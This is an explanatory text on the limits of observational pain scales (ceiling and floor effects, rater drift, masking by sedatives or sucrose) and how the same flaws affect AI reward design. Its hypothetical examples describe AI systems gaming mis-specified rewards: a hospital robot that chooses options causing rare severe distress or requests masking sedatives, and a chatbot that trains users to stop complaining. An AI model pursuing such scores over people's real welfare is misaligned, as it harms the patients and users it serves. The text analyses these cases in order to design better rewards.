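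## Scores that stop distinguishing at the top or bottom

Dividing by expressiveness cannot help when a score is already at the limit of its scale. A toddler who is screaming, kicking and cannot be consoled scores 10 on FLACC, the maximum, and still scores 10 if the pain gets worse. This is a ceiling effect, which occurs when a scale cannot distinguish between states at or beyond its top score. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, such as when people in mild pain and people in no pain all score 0.

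Many scores of 0 do not prove a floor effect, because if everyone on a ward is comfortable, everyone should score 0. There is a floor effect only if some of the patients who score 0 are in more pain than others. A scale can also be good at separating pain from no pain without anyone having shown that a total of 7 means more pain than a total of 4, which leaves doubt about scores across its whole range.

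### Toddlers near the maximum

*Procedural Pain Assessment in Infants and Young Children* (Crellin, 2018) reports the scores for the 100 filmed emergency-department procedures in detail. The clinicians used both FLACC and the Modified Behavioral Pain Scale (MBPS), which scores face, cry and movement for a total of 0 to 10. The table shows the median score during each procedure, with the range of the middle half of scores in brackets.

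| Procedure | FLACC | MBPS | Clinician's pain rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a nasal feeding tube | 10 (9–10) | 9 (8–9.5) | 6.7 (5.3–8) |
| Inserting a drip | 7 (5–9) | 7 (6–8.5) | 4.7 (2–6.4) |
| Giving inhaled medicine | 2 (0–9) | 5 (2–8) | 0 (0–1.1) |
| Measuring blood oxygen | 0 (0–1) | 2 (2–2) | 0 (0–0) |

The median FLACC score for tube insertion was 10, the highest possible, so at least half of the scores were at the maximum. FLACC reaches its maximum easily because each of its five items stops at 2, so a child who shows every sign strongly cannot score any higher. Clinicians also rated pain on a line whose top stood for the "worst possible pain", but they usually rated the pain below that point.

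Once a child's FLACC score was above 2, a higher score was no better evidence that a procedure was painful rather than merely upsetting. Crellin's sensitivity and specificity figures imply that 54 procedures scored above 7, of which 45 (83%) were painful, and that 13 scored above 2 but no higher than 7, of which 11 (85%) were painful. The 9 procedures that scored above 7 but were not painful were almost certainly inhaled medicine. If so, nearly half of the 20 children who had it scored as high as most children who had a tube put up the nose.

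The clinicians' own pain ratings separated the two kinds of procedure much better. The clinicians rated about three quarters of the painful procedures above 4, and none of the painless ones. But as with their other pain ratings, they could see what staff were doing to the child.

A child who is upset beforehand also has less room to score higher. FLACC scores stop at 10, so a child who starts at 8 can gain at most 2 points. Crellin and colleagues found that scores rose by an average of 7.0 points during painful procedures in children who started below 3, but by only 2.7 in those who started at 3 or more. They suggest that the scale may have trouble separating pain from other distress, but acknowledge that the limited range could produce the same pattern.

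This can make a treatment hard to test. In *Lidocaine and phenylephrine versus saline placebo nasal spray* (2019), Craig, Seith and colleagues randomly assigned 107 young children to an anaesthetic spray or salt water before staff inserted a feeding tube, and analysed the 100 who received a tube. The median FLACC score was 9 in both groups, and at least a quarter of the children in each scored 10. If the spray reduced a child's distress from far beyond the top of the scale to just beyond it, the score would not have changed. A spray that made the procedure easy would have brought scores well below 9, so the trial is good evidence against a large benefit. But its confidence interval allowed a reduction of up to 2.7 points, and Crellin and colleagues treat a difference of 2 as clinically meaningful.

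Scores were also close to FLACC's maximum of 10 in an earlier trial of inhaled anaesthetic in 36 children, *Does nebulized lidocaine reduce the pain and distress of nasogastric tube insertion* (2009). The medical publisher NEJM reports median scores during insertion of 9.8 with the anaesthetic and 9.5 with the placebo. But nurses who rated the pain of insertion immediately afterwards, by marking a line, gave lower ratings to the anaesthetic group. The ceiling may have hidden a real benefit, or the children given the anaesthetic may have recovered faster and so influenced the nurses' ratings. The result is even less certain because the researchers stopped the trial early, after finding that inhaling the mist was so distressing.

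### Adults near zero

In nursing homes and intensive care, pain scores cluster at the bottom of the scale much more often than at the top. Of the 238 Dutch residents whom van der Steen and colleagues studied, 121 (51%) scored 0 on PAINAD, and the highest score was 8. Two months later, 52% of those reassessed scored 0, and the highest score was again 8. The highest PAIC15 score was 34 out of 45. American nursing homes seem similar, since about three quarters of the residents in Resnick and colleagues' study scored too low on PAINAD for the analysis to tell them apart.

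Many of the Dutch zeros were probably correct, because most residents who could answer said they had no pain. PAIC15 scores for the same people were more spread out, with only 16% scoring 0 at the first assessment, but the totals hardly correlated with the residents' own ratings of pain intensity. A longer scale can produce fewer zeros without revealing much more about pain if the extra points come from something other than pain.

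de Jong, Tuinebreijer and colleagues (2024), in *Person-Centred Pain Measurement in the ICU*, collected more than 2,000 scores on each of two scales from 75 Dutch burns patients. One scale was CPOT. The other, the Behaviour Pain Scale, has three items scored from 1 to 4, so its lowest total is 3 and its highest 12. The median on the Behaviour Pain Scale was 3 both at rest and for wound care, which means that at least half of the scores were the minimum. The median CPOT score was 0 at rest and 1 for wound care. At least one patient reached CPOT's maximum of 8, but nobody scored above 11 on the Behaviour Pain Scale.

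De Jong and colleagues suggest that the low scores may reflect good pain control, since staff gave extra sedatives and painkillers during wound care. But even with a cut-off of 1, CPOT detected only 55% of the cases that the team counted as unacceptable pain, so the rest must have scored at or very near 0. Nurses also gave each session of wound care a single score, so a session with a short spell of severe pain may still have received a low one.

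Only 3.6% of MBPS scores in Crellin's study were 0, although about three quarters of the clips showed moments that should not have hurt. To score 0 for both face and cry, a child has to be smiling and laughing or giggling, which few toddlers do in an emergency department, so a calm child usually scores about 2. PAINAD avoids this problem by giving 0 to both a smile and a blank face, but it cannot show whether a comfortable patient has become happy. A robot rewarded for lowering PAINAD scores would therefore gain no reward for cheering up a patient who was already comfortable.

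### Does a higher total mean more pain?

Clinicians often read a higher total as more severe pain, and some evidence supports this. Mosele and colleagues, cited by Van der Steen and colleagues, found that PAINAD totals were related to patients' own intensity ratings at several levels of cognitive impairment. Gélinas and colleagues found that CPOT totals followed brain-injured patients' own ratings fairly well while staff turned the patients in bed. In Crellin's study, FLACC scores were higher for tube insertion than for drip insertion, and clinicians also rated tube insertion as more painful.

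FLACC scores also tend to change in the expected direction. Peng, Qu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 15 studies of the scale in *A Systematic Review of the Measurement Properties of Face, Legs, Activity, Cry*. Nine of the studies tested its responsiveness, and the reviewers judged the results supportive. But a score can fall when pain falls without showing how much the pain fell, so a drop from 8 to 4 need not mean that the pain has halved.

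The opposing evidence is harder to dismiss for individual patients. Crellin cites a study of children having burn dressings changed in which nurses could not distinguish moderate from high pain, defined as FLACC scores of 4 and 6. Van der Steen and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether PAINAD totals rise linearly with pain, and they call for research into cut-offs for severe pain. They also cite a study in which PAINAD and three other scales did not show a greater fall in pain among patients given the opioid oxycodone than among those not given it, although a few other studies had better results.

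One reason for the uncertainty is that a total combines how strong the signs are with how many there are. On PAINAD, someone who only grimaces scores 2, however hard they grimace. Someone who frowns, fidgets, moans occasionally and settles at a touch scores 4, but may be in less pain. Totals are also hard to compare between scales. FLACC best separated painful from painless procedures at a cut-off of 2 and the MBPS at 4, so a 4 does not mean the same on both.

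Higher totals probably indicate more pain on average, at least during movement or a painful procedure. That is often enough to compare groups of patients, but a score of 7 in one patient and 5 in another is weak evidence that the first is in more pain.

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. A nurse deciding whether to investigate needs only a reliable cut-off. To decide which patient to see first, the nurse also needs higher totals to mean more pain. Averaging scores also assumes that equal differences in score mean equal differences in pain, so that a rise from 2 to 4 counts the same as a rise from 7 to 9. Crellin and colleagues assumed this when they compared scales, and they acknowledge that no evidence confirms or refutes it. AI training relies on the same assumption, since it usually aims to increase a policy's average reward.

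### A reward with a cap

A ceiling is an extreme case of unequal steps, because any increase beyond the top adds nothing to the score. Suppose a hospital robot can turn patients in bed in two ways, and loses one point of reward for each point of distress on a scale that stops at 10:

score = the smaller of true distress and 10.

Option A always causes a true distress level of 10. Option B causes 4 half the time and 18 the other half.

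| | True distress | Average true distress | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Always 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option B | 4 or 18, equally likely | 11 | 7 |

Option B causes more distress on average, but the robot loses only 7 points for it, so training favours the option that sometimes does severe harm. If B's bad outcome were below 16, B would cause less distress on average. Above 16 the preference is mistaken, and it stays the same however bad the outcome gets, because even a level of 180 would count as 10.

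The exact comparison, including the average of 11, depends on distress coming in equal units, which some may doubt. But with or without equal units, the robot has no incentive to avoid making a patient who already scores 10 feel worse.

Capping a score for something pleasant, such as satisfaction, has the opposite effect on risk. Suppose the score stops at 10. An option that always produces 8 then beats one that produces 2 or 20 with equal chance, because the second option's average falls from 11 to 6 when the 20 is recorded as 10. The policy will tend to avoid options that occasionally help someone a great deal.

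A score with a floor can miss constant mild discomfort. Suppose a person shows signs of distress only when their true distress is above level 2, and a robot loses one point for each level above that. A robot that keeps the person at level 2 all day loses no points. A robot that causes no distress nine times out of ten and level 4 distress the tenth time loses an average of 0.2 points, although the average distress it causes is only 0.4. Training would favour the first robot, which causes five times as much distress on average.

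These errors arise only when people's states reach the ends of the scale. A cap at 10 on PAINAD would have affected none of the Dutch residents' scores. But a developer can't be sure this will remain true, because a policy in training may treat people in ways their carers never did.

### Thumbs, emotion ratings and choices

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating has only two levels, the top and bottom of the scale. Suppose a thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and two chatbots are each rated by 100 users. Chatbot A gets 80 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, and the 20 are all for dull answers. Chatbot B gets 90 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, and the 10 are from users who received dangerous advice about their heart medication. A scores 60 and B scores 80. Some of the users B harmed might even have clicked thumbs-up, if the advice sounded helpful and the harm came later.

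A finer rating scale separates more cases in the middle, but it still has a lowest and a highest score. In RLVER, the emotional-support training method, a simulated user's emotion score cannot fall below 0, so a user who is fed up and one who is in despair can both score 0. Before training, most of the test conversations ended near 0, so the reward did little to distinguish the worst of them from the rest.

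Choices between two answers also have a ceiling, even though the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models on them sets no limit on scores. Under the formula, about 1 person in 150 will choose answer B when answer A's score is 5 points higher, and about 1 in 22,000 will when it is 10 points higher. A developer with a few hundred comparisons would probably see almost everyone choose A in both cases, and could not tell whether B was bad or disastrous.

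### Measuring severe harm separately

The most direct remedy is to detect severe cases separately and add a penalty for them. If a detector flagged every turn in bed that caused a distress level of 18, the robot's loss would be

loss = capped score + penalty × (1 if flagged, otherwise 0).

Option A would still lose 10 points, and option B would lose an average of 7 plus half the penalty. The robot would choose A with any penalty above 6. A penalty of 8 would bring B's average loss to 11, which equals its true average distress.

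A less accurate detector needs a larger penalty. If it caught 60% of the severe cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, it would flag A 10% of the time and B 35% of the time. The penalty would then have to exceed 12 to overcome B's 3-point advantage.

The detector needs information that the capped scale does not provide. If the developer treated every score of 10 as severe, the detector would flag A every time and B only half the time, which would strengthen the robot's preference for B. The developer could instead use injuries that staff discover later, the patient's own account or a clinician's review of the video. For a chatbot, developers could follow up with a sample of users or have people review conversations that mention self-harm or medical treatment.

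Clinical researchers have begun to count severe cases too. Craig (2025) registered a new study of feeding-tube insertion, *A randomised controlled trial of interventions to reduce the pain and distress*, which aims to reduce how often young children experience severe distress. It compares usual care with three drug treatments, one of which includes the opioid fentanyl. The usefulness of the count will depend heavily on the threshold for severe distress. If a FLACC score of 8 were enough, most of the tube insertions in the earlier trials would qualify, and the count would do little to identify which children suffered most.

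To set a penalty, a developer must also decide how many small improvements could make up for one severe harm. A developer unwilling to make that trade could instead reject any policy whose rate of severe harm exceeds a fixed limit. Either method needs enough data to find rare cases. If a chatbot seriously harmed 1 user in 10,000, a random check of 1,000 users would have about a 90% chance of finding no cases. Reviewing the riskiest conversations first would find more cases, but the developer would still need a random sample to estimate how often severe harm happens overall.

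## Disagreement and drift among raters

An observational score depends on the observer as well as the patient. Two nurses may score the same grimace differently, and one nurse may give it a 2 in January and a 1 in July. The second problem is rater drift, a change over time in the score an observer gives to the same behaviour. All the nurses on a ward can also drift together. If two nurses agree perfectly in January and both score the same behaviour one point lower by July, they will still agree perfectly. Someone who checked only their agreement would miss the change and might conclude that the patients were in less pain.

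### Two nurses at the same bedside

In the Lisbon study by Marques and colleagues, two nurses scored each of the 110 intensive-care patients on CPOT at the same time, without consulting each other. Both had completed a 90-minute training session and practised at the bedside. The researchers measured their agreement with a version of kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

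Weighted kappa also gives partial credit for ratings that nearly match. It was between 0.93 and 1.00 when patients were at rest, but only between 0.39 and 0.60 while staff turned them or suctioned their airways. The nurses agreed least when patients were most likely to be in pain, probably because a patient lying still gives observers little to disagree about, whereas during suctioning they have to watch the face, the limbs and the ventilator at once.

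Some of the disagreement was consistent. The table shows each nurse's median score during the procedure, with the range of the middle half of scores in brackets.

| Patients | First nurse | Second nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 63 unconscious | 2 (1–4) | 0 (0–1) |
| 47 conscious | 3 (2–5) | 2 (0–4) |

With the study's threshold of 3, the first nurse would have flagged more than half of the conscious patients and the second fewer than half. Scoring many patients largely cancels out random disagreements but not a consistent difference between raters. If the first nurse had scored the unconscious patients before a new treatment and the second afterwards, the median score would have fallen from 2 to 0 even if the treatment did nothing. The study can't show which nurse was closer to the truth, though scores from a third nurse could have shown whether one of them was unusual.

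Agreement also depends on which signs observers have to score. For *Observing Pain in Individuals with Cognitive Impairment*, Kunz, Crutzen-Braaksma and colleagues (2021) filmed 184 people in five countries while an experimenter pressed on their shoulders. Two observers at a German centre with long experience of reading facial pain scored every video for 15 facial signs. Seven signs rarely appeared even at the strongest pressure. The researchers dropped two of the other eight because these experts agreed so poorly on them.

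### After watching strong pain

Nurses see much more pain than most people do, which may change what they count as pain. *Underestimation of Pain by Health-Care Providers* (Prkachin, Solomon and Ross, 2007) describes a 2004 experiment by Prkachin and others that tested this idea. Observers judged whether short clips of shoulder patients' faces showed pain; some clips showed moderate pain and some showed none. One group saw only these clips. Three other groups saw 1, 5 or 10 clips of strong pain before each judgement.

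The researchers used signal-detection analysis, which separates how well observers can tell pain from no pain (discrimination) from how much evidence they need before they say "pain" (the criterion). In the standard version,

discrimination = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

The hit rate is the observer's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus their specificity. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

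Observers who had seen more strong pain could tell the two kinds of clip apart just as well, but they became less willing to say that someone was in pain. The review does not give the size of the shift, so the figures here are invented for illustration. If an observer's hit rate falls from 80% to 66% after exposure and the false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 10%, discrimination stays at about 1.7 while the criterion rises from 0 to about 0.4. The observer now misses 34% of the pain clips instead of 20%, which is similar to what would happen if a ward raised the cut-off on its pain scale without telling anyone.

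Exposure also affects estimates of how strong the pain is. In *Repeated exposure to others' pain reduces vicarious pain intensity estimation* (Grégoire, Coll and colleagues, 2016), healthy volunteers who had seen faces in intense pain then gave lower estimates of other people's pain than those who had seen neutral faces. A second experiment gave only weak evidence that watching frightened faces might have a similar effect, because volunteers who had watched them did not differ significantly from those who had watched neutral faces.

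Coll, Grégoire and colleagues (2016), in *Repeated exposure to vicarious pain alters electrocortical processing of pain expressions*, found the same reluctance to judge moderate expressions as painful. In their EEG recordings, an early response to faces did not change with exposure, but a later response to pain expressions was weaker. They suggest that these expressions may have stood out less after many stronger ones.

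These experiments make it very plausible that a burns nurse and a school nurse would judge the same wince differently. But they tested people soon after exposure, so they do not show that a nurse's standards keep changing over months or years.

### Do experienced clinicians see less pain?

Seeing a lot of pain does not always lower people's ratings of it. Prkachin, Solomon and colleagues (2001), in *Does Experience Influence Judgements of Pain Behaviour?*, showed observers videos of shoulder patients. Experienced therapists gave lower pain ratings than people with no experience of pain problems. But in a separate comparison of 82 observers, those with a family history of chronic pain gave higher ratings than those without one. Treating many patients may affect ratings differently from living with one person whose pain affects the whole household.

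A 2007 review by Prkachin and colleagues describes a study of burns patients in which more experienced nurses were more likely to underestimate pain and less experienced nurses to overestimate it. The review cites two other studies in which underestimation increased with clinical experience, and four that found no such effect.

Dirupo, Totaro and colleagues (2021), in *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network*, showed videos of faces in pain to four groups of 30 people: first- and second-year medical students, third- and fourth-year students, fifth- and sixth-year students, and people outside medicine. The fifth- and sixth-year students gave ratings about 0.7 of a standard deviation lower than the first- and second-year students did.

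That is a fairly large difference, but the senior students' ratings did not differ significantly from those of people outside medicine, either in this experiment or in a second one with 52 participants. The newest students gave higher ratings than people outside medicine. Perhaps students start medical school unusually alert to pain and then return to normal. The groups contained different people, so the study can't show that any individual's ratings fell.

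### When everyone shifts together

A message that reaches all the staff can change all their scores at once. In an experiment that Prkachin and colleagues also review, doctors and nurses judged patients' pain on a 15-point scale. Those who saw only the patients' faces gave ratings about 4 points below the patients' own. The gap was about 2.5 points for those who also saw the patients' ratings. A third group received the same information, plus a warning that some patients were faking pain to get opioids, and their gap was about 3.5 points. A hospital campaign against opioid misuse might therefore lower pain scores across a ward without reducing agreement among the nurses.

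Staff can also influence one another. In the experiments by Dirupo and colleagues, participants rated each face, then saw what the patient had reported and the average opinion of 20 medical practitioners. Half an hour later, they were unexpectedly asked to rate the faces again. They tended to raise their ratings if the practitioners' average had been higher than their own, and patients' reports had a similar effect. Zhang, Wager and Koban (2023) cite earlier experiments in which other people's opinions changed private judgements as well as public answers. Nurses who discuss their scores may agree more but may also settle on a shared mistake.

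### Drift over several years

Some researchers have followed the same raters for longer, on scales that measure behaviour other than pain. In Ontario, staff in children's mental health services rate how well a child is coping at school, at home and in six other areas. To qualify, they must match standard ratings of ten written cases at least 80% of the time. Barwick, Urajnik and Moore (2012), in *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, asked 455 qualified staff to rate ten cases again after one and three years.

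The average correlation between staff ratings of self-harm and the standard fell from 0.997 at first to 0.977 after a year and 0.961 after three years. Ratings of problems at school became slightly more accurate, and four of the eight areas showed no significant change. Barwick and colleagues suggest that ratings of self-harm may have drifted because staff rarely saw it, or because seeing severely affected children made milder problems seem less serious. The second explanation resembles the exposure effect in the pain experiments. Barwick and colleagues also warn that the changes may be due to chance, since they ran many statistical tests.

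This is reassuring, though less so than the high correlations suggest. Only 225 of the 455 were still in the study after three years. Rating a written case is also easier than rating a real child. An earlier study of such scales found reliabilities of 0.90 for written cases and 0.66 for real ones. A correlation also can't detect a uniform shift. If someone rated every child one level milder than the standard, their ratings would still correlate perfectly with it. The qualifying test would catch this error because it counts exact matches.

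Repeat coding, in which observers score the same recordings again, is a more direct check. Guérin, Gabriels and colleagues (2018) used it in *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research* to test a tool for coding how children behave around animals and other people. Coders agreed with their own earlier coding at a kappa of 0.87 to 0.96, and with one another at 0.81 on average. This is good evidence that trained coders can apply clear definitions consistently, but a nursing-home resident's frown may be harder to code than whether a child touches a guinea pig.

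### Anchor clips

A ward can check for drift by having its nurses score the same recordings, called anchor clips, at intervals. In an invented example, one nurse scores 20 anchor clips and a group of residents every month, and the scores for the clips fall by 0.2 points a month.

| Average score | Start | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Anchor clips | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
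| Residents, corrected for drift | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The residents seem to have improved by 1.2 points. But the clips also "improved" by 1.2 points, and the people in them cannot have felt any better, so the whole improvement is drift. The correction is

true change = change in residents' scores − change in anchor scores.

Even slow drift can matter, because many treatment effects are small. *Implementation of observational pain management protocol to improve pain management* (Liu and Lai, 2014) reports a pilot study of 30 care-home residents in Hong Kong whose average PAINAD score fell from 2.87 to 2.57 between the first and eighth weeks. The fall was not statistically significant, and a rater whose scores drifted down by 0.2 points a month would produce one of about the same size. The planned trial included homes that continued with usual care. This helps separate drift from the effect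 of treatment, because drift should affect both groups equally if the same observer scores both.

Small changes in anchor scores can be hard to detect. If each of the nurse's scores varies randomly by about 1 point, the average change over 20 clips has a standard error of about 0.3, so a drift of 1.2 points would stand out but a drift of 0.2 after one month would not. The clips should also cover the whole range of the scale, because a clip that scores 0 cannot reveal a downward drift. Nurses may remember how they scored a clip, so it helps to mix anchors in with new recordings and replace some anchors from time to time. The new anchors need to be used alongside the old ones for a while so that the two sets can be compared.

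Nurses may also score a patient differently from a recording than at the bedside. *Methods Used and Application of the Mouse Grimace Scale in Biomedical Research* (Whittaker, Liu and Barker, 2021) reviewed 48 studies that scored pain from the faces of laboratory mice, only 10 of which reported how well observers agreed. Three of the studies compared live scoring with later scoring from images, and in two the live scores were significantly lower. A ward that relies on anchor clips should therefore also have a second nurse score some patients at the bedside.

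Comparing raters with a reference observer works best when it checks how high they score as well as how closely they agree. In the five-country study, Kunz and colleagues found excellent agreement with the German observers, and the only significant difference in level was that the Israeli observers scored faces slightly higher. But reference observers can drift too, so long-running programmes need to keep the original scores as well as the people who gave them.

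A research team with video can shuffle the January and July recordings at the end of a study and have someone score them all without knowing the date or treatment. Any difference between the months is unlikely to come from drift, because the same person scored both sets over the same period. Retraining helps raters who have drifted, but it won't necessarily make their scores accurate. In one study that Prkachin and colleagues cite, training in facial signs of pain reduced but did not eliminate health professionals' underestimation of pain.

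### Annotators, users and old reward models

Annotators, the people who label examples for AI training, could drift in the same ways. Someone who spends months reading conversations with people in despair may start to rate ordinary sadness as mild. Annotators may also become stricter as a model improves and its bad answers disappear, giving a 6 to an answer that would once have earned an 8. A developer can test for both kinds of drift by mixing old conversations into the annotators' work without telling them.

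Asking annotators to choose between two answers removes one kind of drift. If an annotator becomes harsher towards both answers equally, the choice stays the same. But choices still change if annotators grow tired of a particular style.

Users who grow accustomed to a system are a harder problem, because the system is scored on their own reactions. Suppose a care-home robot plays a woman her favourite song every evening. She smiled broadly in the first week and barely smiles now, though the song still improves her mood by 3 units. If her expressiveness for this song has fallen from 1.0 to 0.2, the robot observes a gain of only 0.6. A new joke improves her mood by only 1 unit, but the improvement shows fully on her face and earns 1.0, so the robot learns to tell jokes instead. The song's score would be just as low if she had grown bored with it, so the developers would have to ask her, or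 someone who knows her well, which explanation was right.

A reward model that nobody updates gives the same answer the same score every time, so its intra-rater reliability is perfect, but people's reactions can change while its scores stay fixed. Suppose 70% of users preferred enthusiastic answers to plain ones in January, and only 40% do in July. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the January choices give enthusiastic answers an advantage of 0.85 points, while the July choices would give them a disadvantage of 0.41. A model trained on the January choices will still reward enthusiasm in July. To check whether preferences have changed, the developer can show current users the January pairs of answers and compare their choices with the originals. A new model trained on recent reactions would be up to date, but it would also copy any drift in how people express themselves.

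### When the system changes the reactions

An AI's behaviour can also change how people react to it. Suppose a developer subtracts a point for every complaint, and two chatbots each leave 40 of every 100 users dissatisfied. The first responds to complaints by trying again, and 30 of the 40 complain. The second responds with a long apology and a link to a form, so its users learn that complaining is a waste of time, and only 10 of the 40 complain. The first chatbot loses 30 points and the second loses 10, so training favours the second.

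Ordinary drift would affect both chatbots' scores about equally if the developer tested them at the same time. Here the change depends on the chatbot, so it affects the comparison between them. Anchor conversations would not reveal it, because the change is in the users, and annotators and reward models would still score an old complaint as before.

A developer could detect this by randomly assigning users to the two chatbots for a few months, then having everyone use the same third chatbot. If those who had used the second chatbot complained less about the third but reported just as much dissatisfaction in a private survey, the second chatbot had probably taught them not to complain. The developer would have to keep the survey out of the reward, because otherwise training could favour chatbots that change people's survey answers too.

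## Fewer signs of pain without less pain

Users who learn that complaining is useless become quieter without becoming more satisfied. Patients can also show fewer signs of pain while hurting as much as before, and some common treatments may have this effect.

A scale is responsive if its score changes when the patient's pain changes. Researchers usually test this by treating the pain and checking that the score falls, which assumes that the treatment worked. A treatment that reduces pain can lower the score because the patient then grimaces and moans less. But a treatment can also lower the score by suppressing these signs without reducing the pain.

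If noise is ignored and a score is simply pain multiplied by expressiveness, the two routes look like this.

| | Pain | Expressiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| After a painkiller | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| After a sedative that only masks pain | 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

The painkiller halves the pain, but the sedative lowers the pain score more, so a hospital robot rewarded for lowering scores would learn to request the sedative.

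### Pain treatment in dementia

The largest test of whether scores fall when pain is relieved in people with dementia took place in Norway. In *Efficacy of treating pain to reduce behavioural disturbances*, Husebo, Ballard and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 60 nursing-home units with 352 residents to usual care or to eight weeks of stepwise pain treatment with paracetamol, morphine, a patch of the opioid buprenorphine, or pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain. All the residents had moderate or severe dementia. According to *The Interactive Relationship between Pain, Psychosis, and Agitation in People with Dementia*, they also had to reach a minimum agitation score to take part.

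After eight weeks, agitation scores in the treated group had fallen an average of 17%. The group's pain scores had fallen 1.3 points more than the control group's on MOBID-2, a 0-to-10 scale that staff fill in after guiding a resident through a set of movements. *Impact of a stepwise protocol for treating pain on pain intensity* (Sandvik, Selbæk and colleagues, 2014) reports that the scores worsened again in the four weeks after treatment stopped. This suggests that the drugs caused the improvement, but it does not show how, because a sedative's effect would also wear off.

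The results for paracetamol are more informative because it relieves pain without making people drowsy, as a doctor noted in The Irish Times when the trial came out. Sandvik and colleagues found that residents on paracetamol scored 0.7 points lower than the control group after two weeks and 1.3 points lower after eight. They also became slightly better at everyday activities, which is hard to explain by sedation. However, the researchers did not randomly assign residents to particular drugs, so those on paracetamol may have differed from the rest in other ways.

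The improvement may also have come from the observers' expectations. Medical Xpress (2011) reports that the interviewers did not know which treatment each resident had received. But the control units gave usual care rather than a placebo, so the nursing staff probably did know, and they may have expected treated residents to look more comfortable. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, advised caution because the study was not properly blinded.

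The average benefit was also modest, at 1.3 points. Husebo, Ostelo and Strand (2014), in *The MOBID-2 pain scale*, concluded that the scale responds to pain treatment, but that a resident's score has to change by at least 3 points to be clinically relevant and exceed measurement error. An average of 1.3 could still include some residents who improved a great deal. However, they did not find the link they had expected between changes in pain scores and changes in behavioural symptoms. If pain relief calmed the residents, those whose pain scores fell most should also have improved most in behaviour.

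Claud Regnard, whose team developed DisDAT, objected to the trial's approach in a letter to the *British Medical Journal*. According to Bonifer's summary in *Schmerztherapie bei Demenz*, he thought painkillers should come at the end of the search for a cause of agitation, partly because opioids have side effects such as constipation. But paracetamol carries much less risk than an opioid, so it may be reasonable to try it briefly earlier in the search.

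Other trials are harder to interpret. *Effectiveness of treatments for people living with severe dementia* describes one in which a pain management programme lowered observed pain scores, although the two groups did not differ in their use of pain medication. Staff may have relieved pain in other ways, such as by moving people more gently, or the programme may have changed how they scored it. In another trial, observed pain scores fell but estimated pain scores did not.

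In the oxycodone study that van der Steen and colleagues cite, pain scores showed no benefit among people with advanced dementia in geriatric hospitals. Perhaps the scales missed real relief, the drug did little, or the pain in the control group eased by itself. A small blinded trial of oxycodone had a more favourable result, and PAINAD scores also fell after treatment in Jordan's study. Together, the trials make it likely that observational scores can track pain relief in dementia, but only the paracetamol results here provide much evidence against masking.

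### Sugar for newborns

Nurses often give newborns a little sugar solution by mouth before pricking a heel for blood. Dozens of trials have found that babies then cry and grimace less. In 2010, Slater and others at University College Hospital in London tested whether sugar also reduces the brain's response to the injury.

The researchers randomly assigned 59 newborns to receive half a millilitre of either 24% sucrose or sterile water two minutes before a heel lance they needed anyway. Parents, clinicians and researchers did not know which solution each baby received. The researchers scored each baby on the Premature Infant Pain Profile (PIPP), which combines three facial movements with heart rate and blood oxygen and adjusts for the baby's maturity and alertness. They also recorded EEG and measured how strongly the baby's leg pulled away. The main analysis covered 44 babies, 20 given sucrose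 and 24 given water. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Sucrose | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Average PIPP score | 5.8 (3.7 to 7.8) | 8.5 (7.3 to 9.8) |
| Babies whose faces did not change | 7 of 20 | 0 of 24 |
| Average pain-related brain response | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) |

Sucrose lowered the behavioural score by 2.7 points, but the brain response was no smaller. The leg reflex did not differ significantly either. Slater and others concluded that clinicians should not interpret the lower scores as pain relief.

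The trial was well designed but small. Shiroshita, Kirimoto and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 studies of newborns' brain responses in *Can Event-Related Potentials Evoked by Heel Lance Assess Pain Processing in Neonates?* and gave the trial 8 out of 8 for quality, the highest score of the five randomised trials. The confidence interval for the difference in brain response runs from −0.05 to 0.09, so sucrose could have reduced the average response from 0.08 to about 0.03 without the trial detecting it. The result is poor evidence that sucrose has no effect on the brain response, but it still shows that the behavioural score can fall without any visible change in that response.

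Critics also doubt that the brain response measures pain. An editorial published with the trial argued that the researchers had recorded from too small an area of the brain for too short a time. Shiroshita and colleagues point out that a lancet presses on the skin and cuts through the thin outer layer, which holds most pain-sensing nerve endings, into a layer with touch receptors. In adults, the response to a lancet arrives about as quickly as the response to harmless touch. The signal in newborns might therefore partly reflect touch, or how much attention the baby pays to the lance.

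Gursul, Hartley and Slater (2019) argue for the measure in *Nociception and the neonatal brain*. The response grows with the strength of a pinprick and does not appear after a sound, a flash or a light tap. An anaesthetic cream reduces it, although numbing the skin can dull touch as well as pain. These findings make it unlikely that the response is just a reaction to touch.

But pain is emotional as well as sensory, and sugar might make the injury less unpleasant without changing the first burst of brain activity after it. Gursul and colleagues think that sucrose probably reduces distress but not the brain's specific processing of the injury. If so, a baby given sugar is better off, but a clinician who relies on the score would overestimate how much the pain has eased.

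Other studies of sugar and the brain have had conflicting results. Shiroshita and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which glucose, like sucrose, lowered PIPP scores but not the brain response. But in one experiment that Gursul and colleagues review, glucose weakened or blocked activity in the cortex, while breastfed babies showed widespread activity but little pain on their faces. In another, sucrose reduced a change in the EEG at the front of the brain. Gursul and colleagues argue that the 2010 measure is more specific to injury than the measures in these experiments. This is reasonable, but Slater, who led the 2010 trial, co-wrote the review.

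Older children can say whether sucrose relieves their pain. First10EM, an emergency medicine blog, argues that it does not reduce pain in toddlers or school-aged children and has not been shown to relieve pain in anyone able to report it. This is a good reason to doubt that sucrose relieves pain in newborns, although they may respond to sweetness differently.

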